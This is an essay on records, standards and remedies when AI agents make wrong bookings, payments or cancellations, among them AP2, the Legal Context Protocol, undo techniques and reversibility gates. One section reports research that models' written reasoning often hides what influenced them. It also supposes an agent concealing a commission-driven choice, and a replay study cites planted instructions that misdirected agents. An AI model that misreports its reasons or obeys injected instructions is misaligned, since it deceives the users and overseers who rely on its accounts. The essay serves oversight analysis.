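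Australia has tried to use individual appeals to find shared faults sooner. The president of the tribunal created in October 2024 must by law tell ministers and agencies about recurring problems and publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must normally consider in similar cases. Kyrou would like to think that these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017, more than two years before the government stopped it. He concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling by offering to settle.

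Agencies also have to act on what they learn from appeals. In 2024 the Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that most had no agency-wide way of using tribunal outcomes to improve their decisions. That October, the Department of Social Services said it would review debts affected by another income calculation problem using its own reading of the law rather than an August tribunal decision.

Fewer people watch an agent's provider than watch a government department, but the provider can search its own systems much faster. If it learned from one complaint that its agent had been cancelling colleagues' bookings through shared travel accounts, it could look for every similar cancellation and ask the hotels to contact the people affected. The colleague could then be offered his $120 without having to work out that an agent had cancelled his room.

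## What record shows whether the agent was at fault?

A provider can find every booking its agent wrongly cancelled only if it kept a record of them. Deciding a single complaint takes records too. The noisy hotel room could be the user's fault for being vague, the agent's for ignoring the nightclub, or the hotel's for hiding it. Anyone choosing between them would want to know six things:

| Record | In the hotel case | Question left open without it |
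|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | "Quiet", at most $200 | Was quiet a condition or a preference? |
| What the agent was shown | The listing as it stood at the time | Did the hotel hide the nightclub, or did the agent miss it? |
| What the agent chose | This room over the others on offer | Was there a quieter room under $200? |
| What the user approved | Nothing, or a screen with the hotel's name and price | Did she accept the risk herself? |
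| What the seller delivered | The room, and how loud it was that night | Is there anything to complain about? |
| Who was told | Any notices to the user and her colleague | Could either of them have objected in time? |

The listing is especially easy to lose, because the hotel can edit it the day after the complaint. If the hotel adds a line about the nightclub, the agent will look careless for missing a warning that wasn't there when it booked.

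Different companies also hold different records. Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026). A user tells her agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through her account, the agent's provider can show her instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

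### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to make that connection. It is an open standard built around signed mandates, which are digital files recording some of what the user allowed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent would book a room while its user is asleep:

1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate lists the sellers and items it may choose from. The payment mandate sets limits such as a maximum amount, permitted payees and dates.
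2. The user reads both on a screen run by ordinary software, not by an AI model, and approves them with a fingerprint or something similar. The software then signs them. The mandates name the agent's digital key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent picks a room, and the hotel sends it a signed order with the details and price.
4. The agent signs a final version of each mandate for that order. Both contain a hash of the order, a short code calculated from its text that would change if anyone altered it.
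5. The user's wallet checks the payment against her limits before it releases any payment details. The hotel checks the order against the permitted sellers and items.
6. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the user is awake, she can approve the final order herself.

This would deal well with the agent that tried to pay $230, because the wallet would check the payment against the $200 limit and reject it. If the wallet let the payment through, the mandate and the receipt would show who had failed to check. That is a big improvement on an ordinary debit card payment, where the bank never sees the limit.

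### What a signature proves

A digital signature proves that whoever controlled a key signed that exact text. Who controlled the key depends on how the companies set up AP2. In one arrangement, the user signs with a digital credential that a trusted issuer gave her. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after she approves the mandate on a screen the provider controls. The signature is then only the provider's claim that she agreed, and it is the provider's agent that is accused of the mistake.

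AP2 requires the provider to keep the agent away from this key, which protects against a rogue agent but not against a dishonest or careless provider. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft standard for approving high-risk actions, has the same problem. Its receipts prove that a registered key signed the action, but linking that key to a person requires trusting whoever runs the directory.

A signature also can't show that the user read the screen, or that the screen matched what she had told the agent. If she asked for "somewhere quiet" and then approved a list of five hotels, the signature proves only that she approved the list. The agent may have chosen the hotels badly, and her approval will make that harder to argue.

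An earlier version of AP2 included a table of common disputes that distinguished orders the user approved from orders the agent placed without asking. If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the order, her signature on that order is the key evidence. If the agent buys the wrong shoes without asking, the adjudicator compares the order with the limits she signed. The table was only a guide, because each payment network sets its own rules on liability.

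### Evidence without a remedy

Luitel objects that AP2 shows how evidence could travel between companies but doesn't decide who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its records or how anyone can retrieve them. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) is the same article under a harsher headline that calls AP2 "no help" when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

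The headline is overstated. In the shirt example, an agent told only to search would have no signed mandate to buy, so a shop that required one would refuse the order. The purchase goes through when the shop instead accepts the agent's standing access to the user's account, which she may have granted weeks earlier.

Luitel's narrower point is right, and the AP2 documentation largely confirms it. The documentation puts dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside the protocol's scope, and describes the aim as giving payment networks evidence on which to base their own liability rules. Leaving liability rules to the networks is reasonable, because a technical standard can't make Visa refund anyone and the networks already run dispute systems that could use the evidence.

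The defence is much weaker on retention and retrieval. A signed mandate is no use as evidence once the provider has deleted it, and a standard could easily set a minimum retention period. The documentation says an automatic way to fetch the checkout mandate would be very useful, but leaves it for later.

The earlier version of AP2 also included the principle that responsibility should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the agent only if one of its crucial decisions turned out to be wrong. It didn't list the agent's provider among the real-world parties who might pay, so if the agent is at fault, somebody still has to decide which company is responsible.

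Others may fill these gaps. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group best known for its login standards, is developing specifications for agent payments based on AP2 and Mastercard's similar system, Verifiable Intent. In July 2026 US senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents with delegated authority to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that link the provider, the shop and the payment service. The US standards agency NIST is also working on agents' identity and permissions, but it proposes to start with agents inside organisations, so its work wouldn't cover a consumer's shirt order at first.

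### Evidence for sellers

Sellers are getting help sooner. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, announced on 25 November that it was giving merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Since March, merchants using its payment service have also been able to read the cardholder's bank's reason for a chargeback when one is available, according to Shopify's *Issuer memos now available for disputes* (2026).

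This should help an honest seller whose customer lies, but a shop's software can't record what the customer told her agent. If the seller has well-organised records and the customer has only her memory of a conversation, the bank may side with the seller even when the agent ignored her instructions. She needs her own evidence, and only the agent's provider is likely to have it.

### The Legal Context Protocol

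A different standard, the Legal Context Protocol, records the seller's terms. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched it in June 2026. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent fetches the seller's terms before it pays and checks them against a hash the seller has quoted. The payment record includes the hash, and both sides keep a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either can recalculate the hash to show which version applied.

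In the hotel case, this could prove that the rate was non-refundable when the agent booked. It could also prove that the hotel promised a quiet room, but only if the promise was in the terms document and not just on the listing page. It wouldn't show what the user had asked for.

Sources disagree about whether the protocol can stop a purchase. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The American Arbitration Association says it is "not a checkpoint" and doesn't slow or block a deal. The draft standard fits the association's account better. It lets a seller require a signed acceptance of its terms, so an agent that can't sign won't get the deal. But the agent may be able to sign by itself, so a pause for human approval would have to come from the agent's software or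 the seller's.

What the protocol can prove also depends on how much of it a seller adopts. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only a file with one field, the web address of the terms, and makes hashes and signatures optional. At the lowest level of adoption, the agent accepts the terms just by going ahead, and nothing proves later what the terms were. According to the protocol's own guidance, no binding authority has settled whether such an acceptance binds the agent's user.

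That uncertainty matters because the terms can also specify how the parties settle disputes. An agent might accept private arbitration in a fraction of a second, and the record would then be strong evidence that the user had given up her chance to go to court. The association has an obvious interest in arbitration, though its protocol doesn't require any particular process.

### Why "quiet" is hard to prove

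The systems that check agents' purchases work best with numbers and names. In Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, software enforces limits on the amount, payee and merchant, while brand, colour and size only provide context, according to agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*. Even for a simple request like a blue shirt, a person therefore has to check afterwards whether the agent bought the right thing.

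It is much harder to prove that an agent ignored a request for "quiet" than a request for "blue". A room that is silent in the afternoon may be loud at midnight, and a guest who sleeps with earplugs may not care. The user would have to show what she meant by "quiet", that the room fell short of it, and that the agent could have known this before booking. American Express reserves the right to refuse claims based on requests of this kind.

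AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit if they supply a procedure that software can use to check each one. A developer could write one for "no bar or nightclub in the building", though not for "quiet" itself, and the hotel's software would need reliable data on its neighbours to run the check. If the software doesn't recognise the limit, the check fails, and the hotel can ask the user to approve the final order herself.

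Turning a user's wish into checkable limits can introduce new mistakes. The agent might translate "quiet" as "at least four stars", and the user might approve this without much thought. Luitel therefore suggests that the provider keep her original words alongside the structured version, so that an investigator can compare them. This seems essential, because otherwise the record would show that the agent followed its limits but omit the mistranslation.

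### Can the agent explain itself?

Research from 2025 gives good reasons not to rely on the agent's own account of why it chose the room. That account would be the most convenient evidence, because modern AI models write out their reasoning before they act and the provider can save it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

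A hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission could influence the agent in much the same way. The agent might choose that hotel because of the commission but write that it chose it for the convenient location. If the location really was convenient, nothing in the explanation would look false.

An agent's explanation of its action, given afterwards, may be plausible but wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which was not what it had done. An agent asked a week later why it booked a room could easily make the same mistake.

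METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2025, however, that models almost always revealed their use of a clue when it was so complicated that they had to work through it in writing. A long comparison of 12 hotels might therefore leave a more accurate record of the agent's reasoning than a quick choice between two. All of these tests used models well over a year old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's agents. Still, a provider that wants to rely on its agent's explanation should have to show that the model behind it gives accurate explanations.

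Records of what the agent did are better evidence. If the log shows that it opened a page mentioning the nightclub, the provider can't argue that the information was unavailable. The provider could also rerun the agent on a saved copy of the page. If it books the room in 90 of 100 runs with the nightclub sentence and in 92 of 100 without it, the warning evidently made little difference, whatever reasons the agent gave. This test works only if the provider has kept the page and can still run the same model.

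The agent's written reasoning is still worth saving, mainly as evidence against the provider. If the agent wrote "The reviews mention a nightclub, but the price is good", that would damage the provider's case. A claim that the agent had carefully checked for noise should count for much less unless the log shows the check.

### Who keeps the record, and who should lose without it

Under AP2, the agent or seller may be able to supply the checkout mandate, and the agent, wallet, card network or payment processor may be able to supply the payment mandate. The user isn't on either list, so unless she saved her own record, she may have to request one from the company she is complaining about.

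Records can also disappear before a dispute begins. Visa requires order confirmations from agents to stay available for at least 120 days, but cardholders have up to 540 days to file some disputes. A sensible rule would make every company keep its part of the record until the last deadline for disputing that purchase has passed. Mandates often expire within days or even minutes. An agent can't use an expired mandate to buy something else, but the mandate is still good evidence if somebody kept it.

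When a record is missing, the party that could most easily have kept it should lose on the point the record would have settled. The provider is normally that party for the user's instructions and the pages the agent read. If a user says she set a $200 limit and the provider has no log, the decision-maker should accept her account unless it's implausible. The hotel should be responsible for keeping records of its listing, and a user who runs her own agent should be responsible for keeping its logs.

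Without such a rule, a provider could improve its chances by deleting evidence. The EU's new product liability rules similarly already let a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. But those rules don't cover a purely financial loss such as the $180.

Some users will lie, but a provider can defeat a false claim by producing the instruction, and storing a few lines of text costs almost nothing. A more serious problem is that the provider isn't a party to a chargeback. If the bank applied this rule in a chargeback, the hotel would lose $180 because another company had failed to keep its records. The rule is fair only in a claim against the provider, or if the hotel can recover the money from the provider.

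### Privacy and the colleague

A complete record could reveal far more than anyone needs to settle the dispute. The user may have told her agent that she wanted a quiet room because she was recovering from an operation. If the provider keeps every conversation for 540 days, a data breach could expose that information and harm her more than a noisy room would.

AP2 limits this by showing each company only the parts of a mandate it needs. The hotel sees the permitted sellers and items that apply to its order, while her $200 limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet, the network and the payment processor. Hiding the limit from the hotel also helps her get a lower price, because a hotel that knew she would pay $200 might not offer the room for $180. In disputes, Verifiable Intent goes further and, according to the Legal Context Protocol, shows the dispute system only whether the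 purchase fell within the user's limits.

That works for a price limit but not for "quiet", where the decision-maker has to read what she wrote. The provider could keep the relevant sentences encrypted, open them only if she disputes the purchase, and delete them once the deadline passes. The saved hotel listing usually contains nothing private and may settle the case by itself, so the provider has little excuse for not keeping it.

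None of this helps the colleague at present, because AP2 gives him no role and its mandates cover purchases and payments, not cancellations. Developers could define a cancellation mandate that the hotel would have to check before releasing a room. The agent couldn't have produced a mandate approved by the colleague, so he would have kept his booking.

If the hotel didn't make that check, he would need to know only whether he or anyone entitled to act for him had authorised the cancellation. He could get a yes or no by quoting an action identifier like the one Shi and DiFranzo propose.

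## Can the agent's software undo what it did?

Software can often undo an agent's changes to files and databases that the user controls. Bookings, payments and messages are partly under other people's control, so the agent can usually repair only some of the damage by taking another action, such as cancelling a booking.

### Three ways to recover from a failed booking

Suppose an agent reserves a flight and a hotel room, but the payment for both fails. The user now has two unpaid reservations in her name. Programmers have three long-established techniques for cleaning up after a job that stops halfway.

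With rollback, the software saves a copy of everything before it starts and restores that copy if something goes wrong. This works well for a document, but for the trip it restores only the agent's own records. The airline and the hotel still have their reservations, and the agent may book everything again because it no longer has a record of them.

A staged commit keeps every step provisional until all of them can go through. The agent asks the airline and the hotel to hold a seat and a room, and confirms them only when the payment is ready. Restate, which makes software for running multi-step jobs, notes in its documentation that such holds usually expire after a set time, even if the agent crashes. But the agent still has to confirm the two bookings one after the other, so the hotel could refuse after the airline has accepted. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) explains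 that the agent's software can't prevent this unless the companies' own systems support a joint commit.

The remaining technique gives each step a compensating step that offsets it. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed it in *SAGAS* (1987) for database jobs lasting hours or days, which would otherwise lock records that other people needed. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order. Here it would cancel the hotel and then the flight. If the hotel charges $30 to cancel, the user loses $30 and has no trip. A chargeback is also a compensating step, though a bank carries it out.

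Compensation reverses the agent's action without restoring the old state, so that changes other people have made since are kept. Suppose a flight had 40 reservations before the agent made one, and two other passengers then booked, bringing the total to 43. Cancelling the agent's seat should leave 42 reservations. Restoring the saved total of 40 would also erase the other two passengers' bookings.

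The compensating step can fail too, for example because the hotel's cancellation page is down. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested handling such failures with backup code or human repair. The agent may also not know whether a step worked. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, a 2026 paper, notes that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the $480 payment went through just before the error, an agent that tries again could pay twice. A common safeguard is to attach a unique number to the payment so that the processor can recognise a repeated request.

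### Acting first and checking afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed using undo to reduce the need for approval in advance. They argued that people find it hard to check an agent's code or commands but can often tell whether the result is right. The agent would therefore act first, and the user would check the result and undo it if necessary. Limits on the agent's access would contain any damage she couldn't undo. For example, she might let the agent order a pizza, accepting that it could go to the wrong address, but not give it access to her bank account.

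Patil and colleagues' prototype pairs actions in online services with reversing actions, such as sending a Slack message and deleting it. If an action has no listed reversal, a language model suggests one, and the system records whether it worked. They describe this as letting the model be wrong at most once, which is tolerable for a Slack message but not for a large payment. For databases, the prototype can keep a change provisional until the user accepts it. For files, it uses Git, a program that stores earlier versions. An email can't be unsent after a short time, so the user protects herself by letting the agent read her mail but not send any.

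Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested recovery more directly in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. Their software logs an agent's actions. When an action fails, the software retries it, looks for an alternative and, if that fails too, runs steps to compensate for the actions already completed. In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. With the software, the agent succeeded in two of three attempts, but it failed all three when they repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Three attempts are too few to compare the models, but these results give little reason to trust the software with a real group booking.

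Recovery software can also do too much. Perera and colleagues tested a rival system that plans the whole job in advance. Without the usual limits, it got stuck replanning and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating steps. By contrast, when their own software can't find a compensating step for an action, it proceeds as if the action had no side effects. It could therefore treat the recovery as complete while the user's $480 was still gone.

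Mohammadi and colleagues' system holds back irreversible actions until the whole job is ready. In 500 trials, they made a job fail or become invalid when it was due to send an email. Their system sent none of the emails, while compensation alone sent 80% and restoring a saved state sent 40%. But when they wrongly labelled the email as reversible, their system sent 60%. Its protection depends on someone correctly identifying irreversible actions beforehand.

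Few developers seem to have built a way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Shi and DiFranzo found that two of the 63 documents they examined clearly described recovery.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes sorting agents' actions into five classes. The examples below apply its definitions to travel.

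| Class | Definition | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a hotel listing | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The user can put back exactly what was there | Editing a private itinerary after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Booking a room with a $30 cancellation fee | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
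| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can use the shared travel account | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the action or compensate for it | Emailing a passport scan to a stranger | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action qualifies as R1 only if someone recorded the whole earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Cancelling the colleague's booking doesn't qualify, because only the hotel can reinstate it and the hotel may already have resold the room.

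Agents act by calling tools, functions such as "send email" or "edit file". Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Their classifier starts with the most serious effect a tool could have and lowers the class only if the request fits a written rule. For example, a file-editing tool drops to R0 if the agent asks only for a preview. A tool with no entry and no trusted label counts as R4. A company can lower some actions to R1 by saving a backup, but the software must confirm the backup before the agent acts.

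A gate then uses the class to decide whether the agent needs approval. By default, it requires a person's approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions, and leaves R0 and R1 to whatever rules the user's software already has. It also tracks the agent through a session, so once the agent has read data, any tool that could send data out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

#### Comparison with existing labels

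MCP tools can already carry labels such as "read-only" and "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their own draft classes for 118. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the gate would require approval. Using the labels, the gate would have let through 20 tools that the draft classes sent to a person, and stopped 41 that the draft classes let through. The labels can't mark an action as compensable, so all 13 R2 tools in the comparison were put in the wrong class.

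"Misplaced" is accurate only if the draft classes are right, which is far from certain. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and agreed with the draft on only 75. The disagreement was worst for R1, where Sufi kept one of the 31 tools and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. Wrongly labelling a tool R1 is especially dangerous because the suggested policy lets an agent take R1 actions without asking.

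#### Replaying recorded actions

Waghmare and Sufi also worked out where their gate would have paused an agent in 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. In 29 of them, a planted instruction had misdirected the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The gate would have paused all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that pauses before any action that changes data. The gate did better only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data, and when the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reading, its total also fell to 18.

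In 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. The simpler rule would have triggered 1,895. Of the 770 runs that the agent completed successfully, only 119 would have had no interruption. That many requests could cause approval fatigue, and a replay can't show whether people would have refused the 29 harmful actions.

*POLAR* (2026) describes software that, before each action, searches for a sequence of steps to reverse it and scores how well they would work. This could catch cases that a fixed label misses, but a person still has to describe how each tool's effects can be reversed.

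### Undo can erase other people's work

Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests show why an undo command isn't enough, even for files. An agent edited a document, and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work, in all four versions of the test. A program that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the other person had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

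A database test had a similar result. The agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted both. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared the states before and after would have shown a perfect recovery.

Other results depended on details a user would hardly think about. Undoing a commit in Git normally worked, but it lost the record of a merge in progress. After the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor didn't come back in any of the three. These results show that the same action can be reversible on one computer but not on another. They don't show how often undo fails, because the researchers chose the cases to test particular claims.

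### When someone has relied on the action

Deleting a message doesn't make its reader forget it. A hotel that has resold a room can't give it back to the original guest without moving the new one. At the gym, giving the member his old place on the waitlist would push back everyone who had moved up, and would be useless once the class was over. A payee who has spent the money may be unable to return it.

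The agent might also make things worse by trying to repair a mistake. If it cancelled a colleague's booking in error, it could cancel somebody else's to make room for that colleague. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats compensation, meaning an attempt to repair an earlier action, as a separate action that needs its own authorisation, which is a sensible precaution.

Suppose the user gives up the room and the hotel sells it to a traveller, who then buys a $250 non-refundable train ticket. Returning the room to the colleague would make up for his $120 loss but could cost the traveller $250, although she did nothing wrong. It would be better to leave her booking alone and pay the colleague $120.

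*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The user forfeits the deposit if her application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands her entire bank history and biometric identification. Security software blocks the request and ends the job, so she keeps her privacy but loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to hand over the data. No compensating step can recover the deposit, so Bhatia and Neuman think the software should let her choose which loss to accept before ending the job.

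That seems right when both losses are hers, but it would be wrong to let the user choose to take the traveller's room. A better rule would be like the cautious approach to files, in which the agent may reverse its action only if nobody else has acted on it since. Otherwise, the person who would lose from the reversal should have to agree, or a court or other independent decision-maker should settle it. The hotel could offer the traveller another room and some money to move, and if she refused, the colleague would get compensation. This is harder to automate than the file test. A file shows later edits, but the hotel's records don't show whether a guest has bought a train ticket, so somebody has to ask her.

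When agents from several companies work together, it may also be unclear who must make the repair. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching the compensating step to the permission one agent passes to another, so that the second agent has instructions for undoing its work. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle which company is legally responsible for undoing it.

Bhatia and Neuman also warn that easy undo could make agents more careless. If a developer can cancel mistakes easily, it has less reason to make the agent check what the user wants. An agent could book five hotels, let the user pick one, and then cancel the other four, which would have to resell their rooms. Bhatia and Neuman would count every reversal against the agent's reputation, even if it did no damage. They haven't measured whether developers behave this way, and researchers still debate the similar claim that seat belts make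 drivers take more risks. But developers do have this incentive whenever they gain from fewer approval requests and somebody else pays for the cancellations.

### Putting a price on actions

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) suggests pricing each action with outside effects before the agent takes it, much as an insurer prices a risk. The price, or toll, is the risk of loss if the agent acts minus the risk if it takes a safer default. For a payment, the default might be a draft that waits for approval. A contract fixes the defaults in advance so that the agent's operator can't choose a risky default to make the toll look small.

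Suppose an agent wants to cancel a booking that looks unused, and there is a 10% chance that someone will lose $120 as a result. If the toll is the average extra loss, it is $12, though Chen's method can also give more weight to large losses. An agent with a risk budget of $20 could go ahead and have $8 left. If it then tried a second cancellation with the same toll, the gate would block it, substitute the safer default, or ask a person.

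An operator might try to avoid a high toll by splitting one large action into several small ones. Chen prevents this by basing each toll on the total exposure so far:

toll = Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

Here E is the exposure before the action, ΔE is what the action adds, and Φ gives the total toll for any level of exposure. If Φ(E) = E²/10,000, a $200 payment has a toll of $4. Two $100 payments have tolls of $1 and $3, so splitting the payment doesn't lower the total. This holds only within the accounts and period that the contract treats as one unit, so an operator could still evade the toll by using accounts that the contract doesn't link.

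Chen also proves, under stated assumptions, that an action always carries a positive toll if it could cause an extra loss that no later step can fully remove. Such tolls could steer agents towards actions that are easier to undo. Suppose the hotel offers a non-refundable room for $180 and a refundable one for $190, and there is a 10% chance that the room is unsuitable. The non-refundable room then carries an average loss of $18, which brings its full cost to $198. An agent that counted the toll would choose the refundable room, and the user could cancel when she noticed the nightclub on a map.

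A risk budget limits the risk an agent takes but doesn't cap the loss that follows. A 1% chance of losing $10,000 averages out to $100, so it could fit within a $100 budget and still end in a $10,000 loss. Someone would need to hold enough money to pay it. Chen's guarantee also requires the estimated tolls to be high enough, and gaps in today's incident databases will make good estimates hard to produce.

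Pricing could help the colleague if the contract covered losses to third parties. The insurer or the agent's provider could then pay him $120, even though nobody can give him back the night. If the contract covered only the user's losses, the toll would not include the colleague's loss, and the agent would have no financial reason to avoid cancelling his booking.

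## Should an agent wait before its action becomes final?

An agent that finds a $180 hotel room at 2 a.m. could book it at once, or it could put the room on hold, message the user and let the booking become final at 2 p.m. unless she objects. The delay gives her the morning to look up the address and see, for example, that there is a nightclub nearby, but the hotel may not agree to hold the room, and the price may rise. Governments, banks and shops have used delays like this for decades, mostly against fraud and high-pressure selling. Their experience gives some idea of when waiting would help with agents.

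### Approval, objection and withdrawal

An objection window is a set period before an action becomes final in which someone can stop or challenge it. Approval comes earlier, before the agent acts, and a right to withdraw comes later, once the deal is binding. If nobody responds, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, an action in an objection window becomes final, and a deal with a right to withdraw stays binding.

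| | If nobody responds | Who can use it | Effect on the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent doesn't book | The user | None until she approves |
| Objection window | The booking becomes final | Anyone with notice and a right to object | It holds a room it may not sell |
| Right to withdraw | The booking stands | The user | It may have to refund a completed sale |

ChatGPT Wallet relies on approval, so the agent can't proceed while the user is asleep. An objection window lets the agent keep working, but silence counts as consent, which is harsh on someone who never saw the message. A right to withdraw lets the user inspect what she bought, though by then the seller may have shipped the goods or turned other customers away.

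Only the objection window clearly gives the colleague a role. The hotel could tell him that it will cancel his booking at 2 p.m. unless he objects. He has no approval to give because the agent isn't his, and he has no purchase to withdraw from.

### *Goldberg v Kelly* and *Mathews v Eldridge*

The US Supreme Court has considered a similar question, whether the government must hear a person before taking something away from them or can hear them afterwards.

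In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their payments and let them reply in writing, but they could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court held that they were entitled to a hearing beforehand, where they could speak, question witnesses and put their case to an impartial decision-maker. Someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while she waited, and having to find money for food and rent would make it harder to fight the decision.

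Six years later, in *Mathews v Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. It weighed three factors:

1. How much the decision affects the person's interests.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help.
3. The government's interests, including the cost and administrative work of the extra safeguard.

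Disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, so the Court thought losing them for a time would usually be less disastrous. The decision to stop them also rested largely on written medical reports, which a hearing was less likely to correct, and Eldridge would receive back pay if he won. A final decision took more than a year at the time. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

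The two sides in *Mathews* disagreed about the error rate. Officials had reversed between 3.3% and 58.6% of decisions, depending on which cases they counted, and overturn rates are hard to interpret today for the same reason.

These rulings bind governments, not a company whose agent books hotels, but their reasoning carries over quite well. The case for waiting is strongest when the harm happens before anyone can hear the complaint. A refund next month fully repairs a mistaken $180 payment for most users, but not for one who needed the money for rent this week. No later payment gives the colleague a bed on the night he needed it.

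### Delays on bank transfers

British banks have had the power to hold suspicious transfers since 30 October 2024. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a bank must find reasonable grounds to suspect dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It must also need more time to make enquiries. FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets the limit at four business days and states that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious.

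The power would cover an agent's transfer to a fake hotel but not one to a real hotel with a nightclub downstairs, because in that case nobody has been dishonest. If the delay makes a customer late with a credit card bill, her bank must cover the resulting interest and charges. It doesn't have to compensate her for missing an investment, so it presumably wouldn't have to compensate her for losing a hotel room either.

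Nobody has good figures on how well these holds work. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of scams sent over the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But it evaluated other policies, and it attributes the drop partly to the rule that makes banks reimburse victims, which took effect about three weeks before the power to delay payments. Banks told Frontier Economics that they were holding more payments, but supplied no comparable data on how many they held or how many of those were genuine.

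Some older evidence comes from an undated paper by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which argued for the power to delay payments. One bank cancelled any suspicious payment it couldn't resolve by the end of the next business day. It resolved 62% of its alerts in time and cancelled the payments behind the other 38%. Customers resubmitted payments accounting for 8% of all alerts, and the bank never learned what happened with the remaining 30%. Those customers may have escaped a scam, or they may have paid the criminal through another bank. At a different bank, which was willing to wait longer, 92% of confirmed scams came to light on the same day and about 5% after the next business day. Most of the benefit seems to come early, although the slow cases can involve people's life savings.

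Two cases in the same paper suggest that it matters who hears about the payment. A man who wanted to send money to a bogus investment was hostile when the police visited. His wife, who hadn't known about the investment, asked the officer to come back the next day, when their son would be there. After that visit, the man accepted that it was a scam. By contrast, a 76-year-old woman kept going to her branch to have the blocks on her account removed, and lost £262,000.

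#### China and Singapore

From 1 December 2016, China used a much blunter delay, requiring banks to wait 24 hours before completing most transfers that people made at cash machines. The sender could cancel in the meantime, as China Daily's *China regulates banking cards to counter telecom fraud* (2016) reported. The bank ICBC describes a customer who suspected fraud on the rule's first day and asked staff for help. They cancelled the transfer in under ten minutes.

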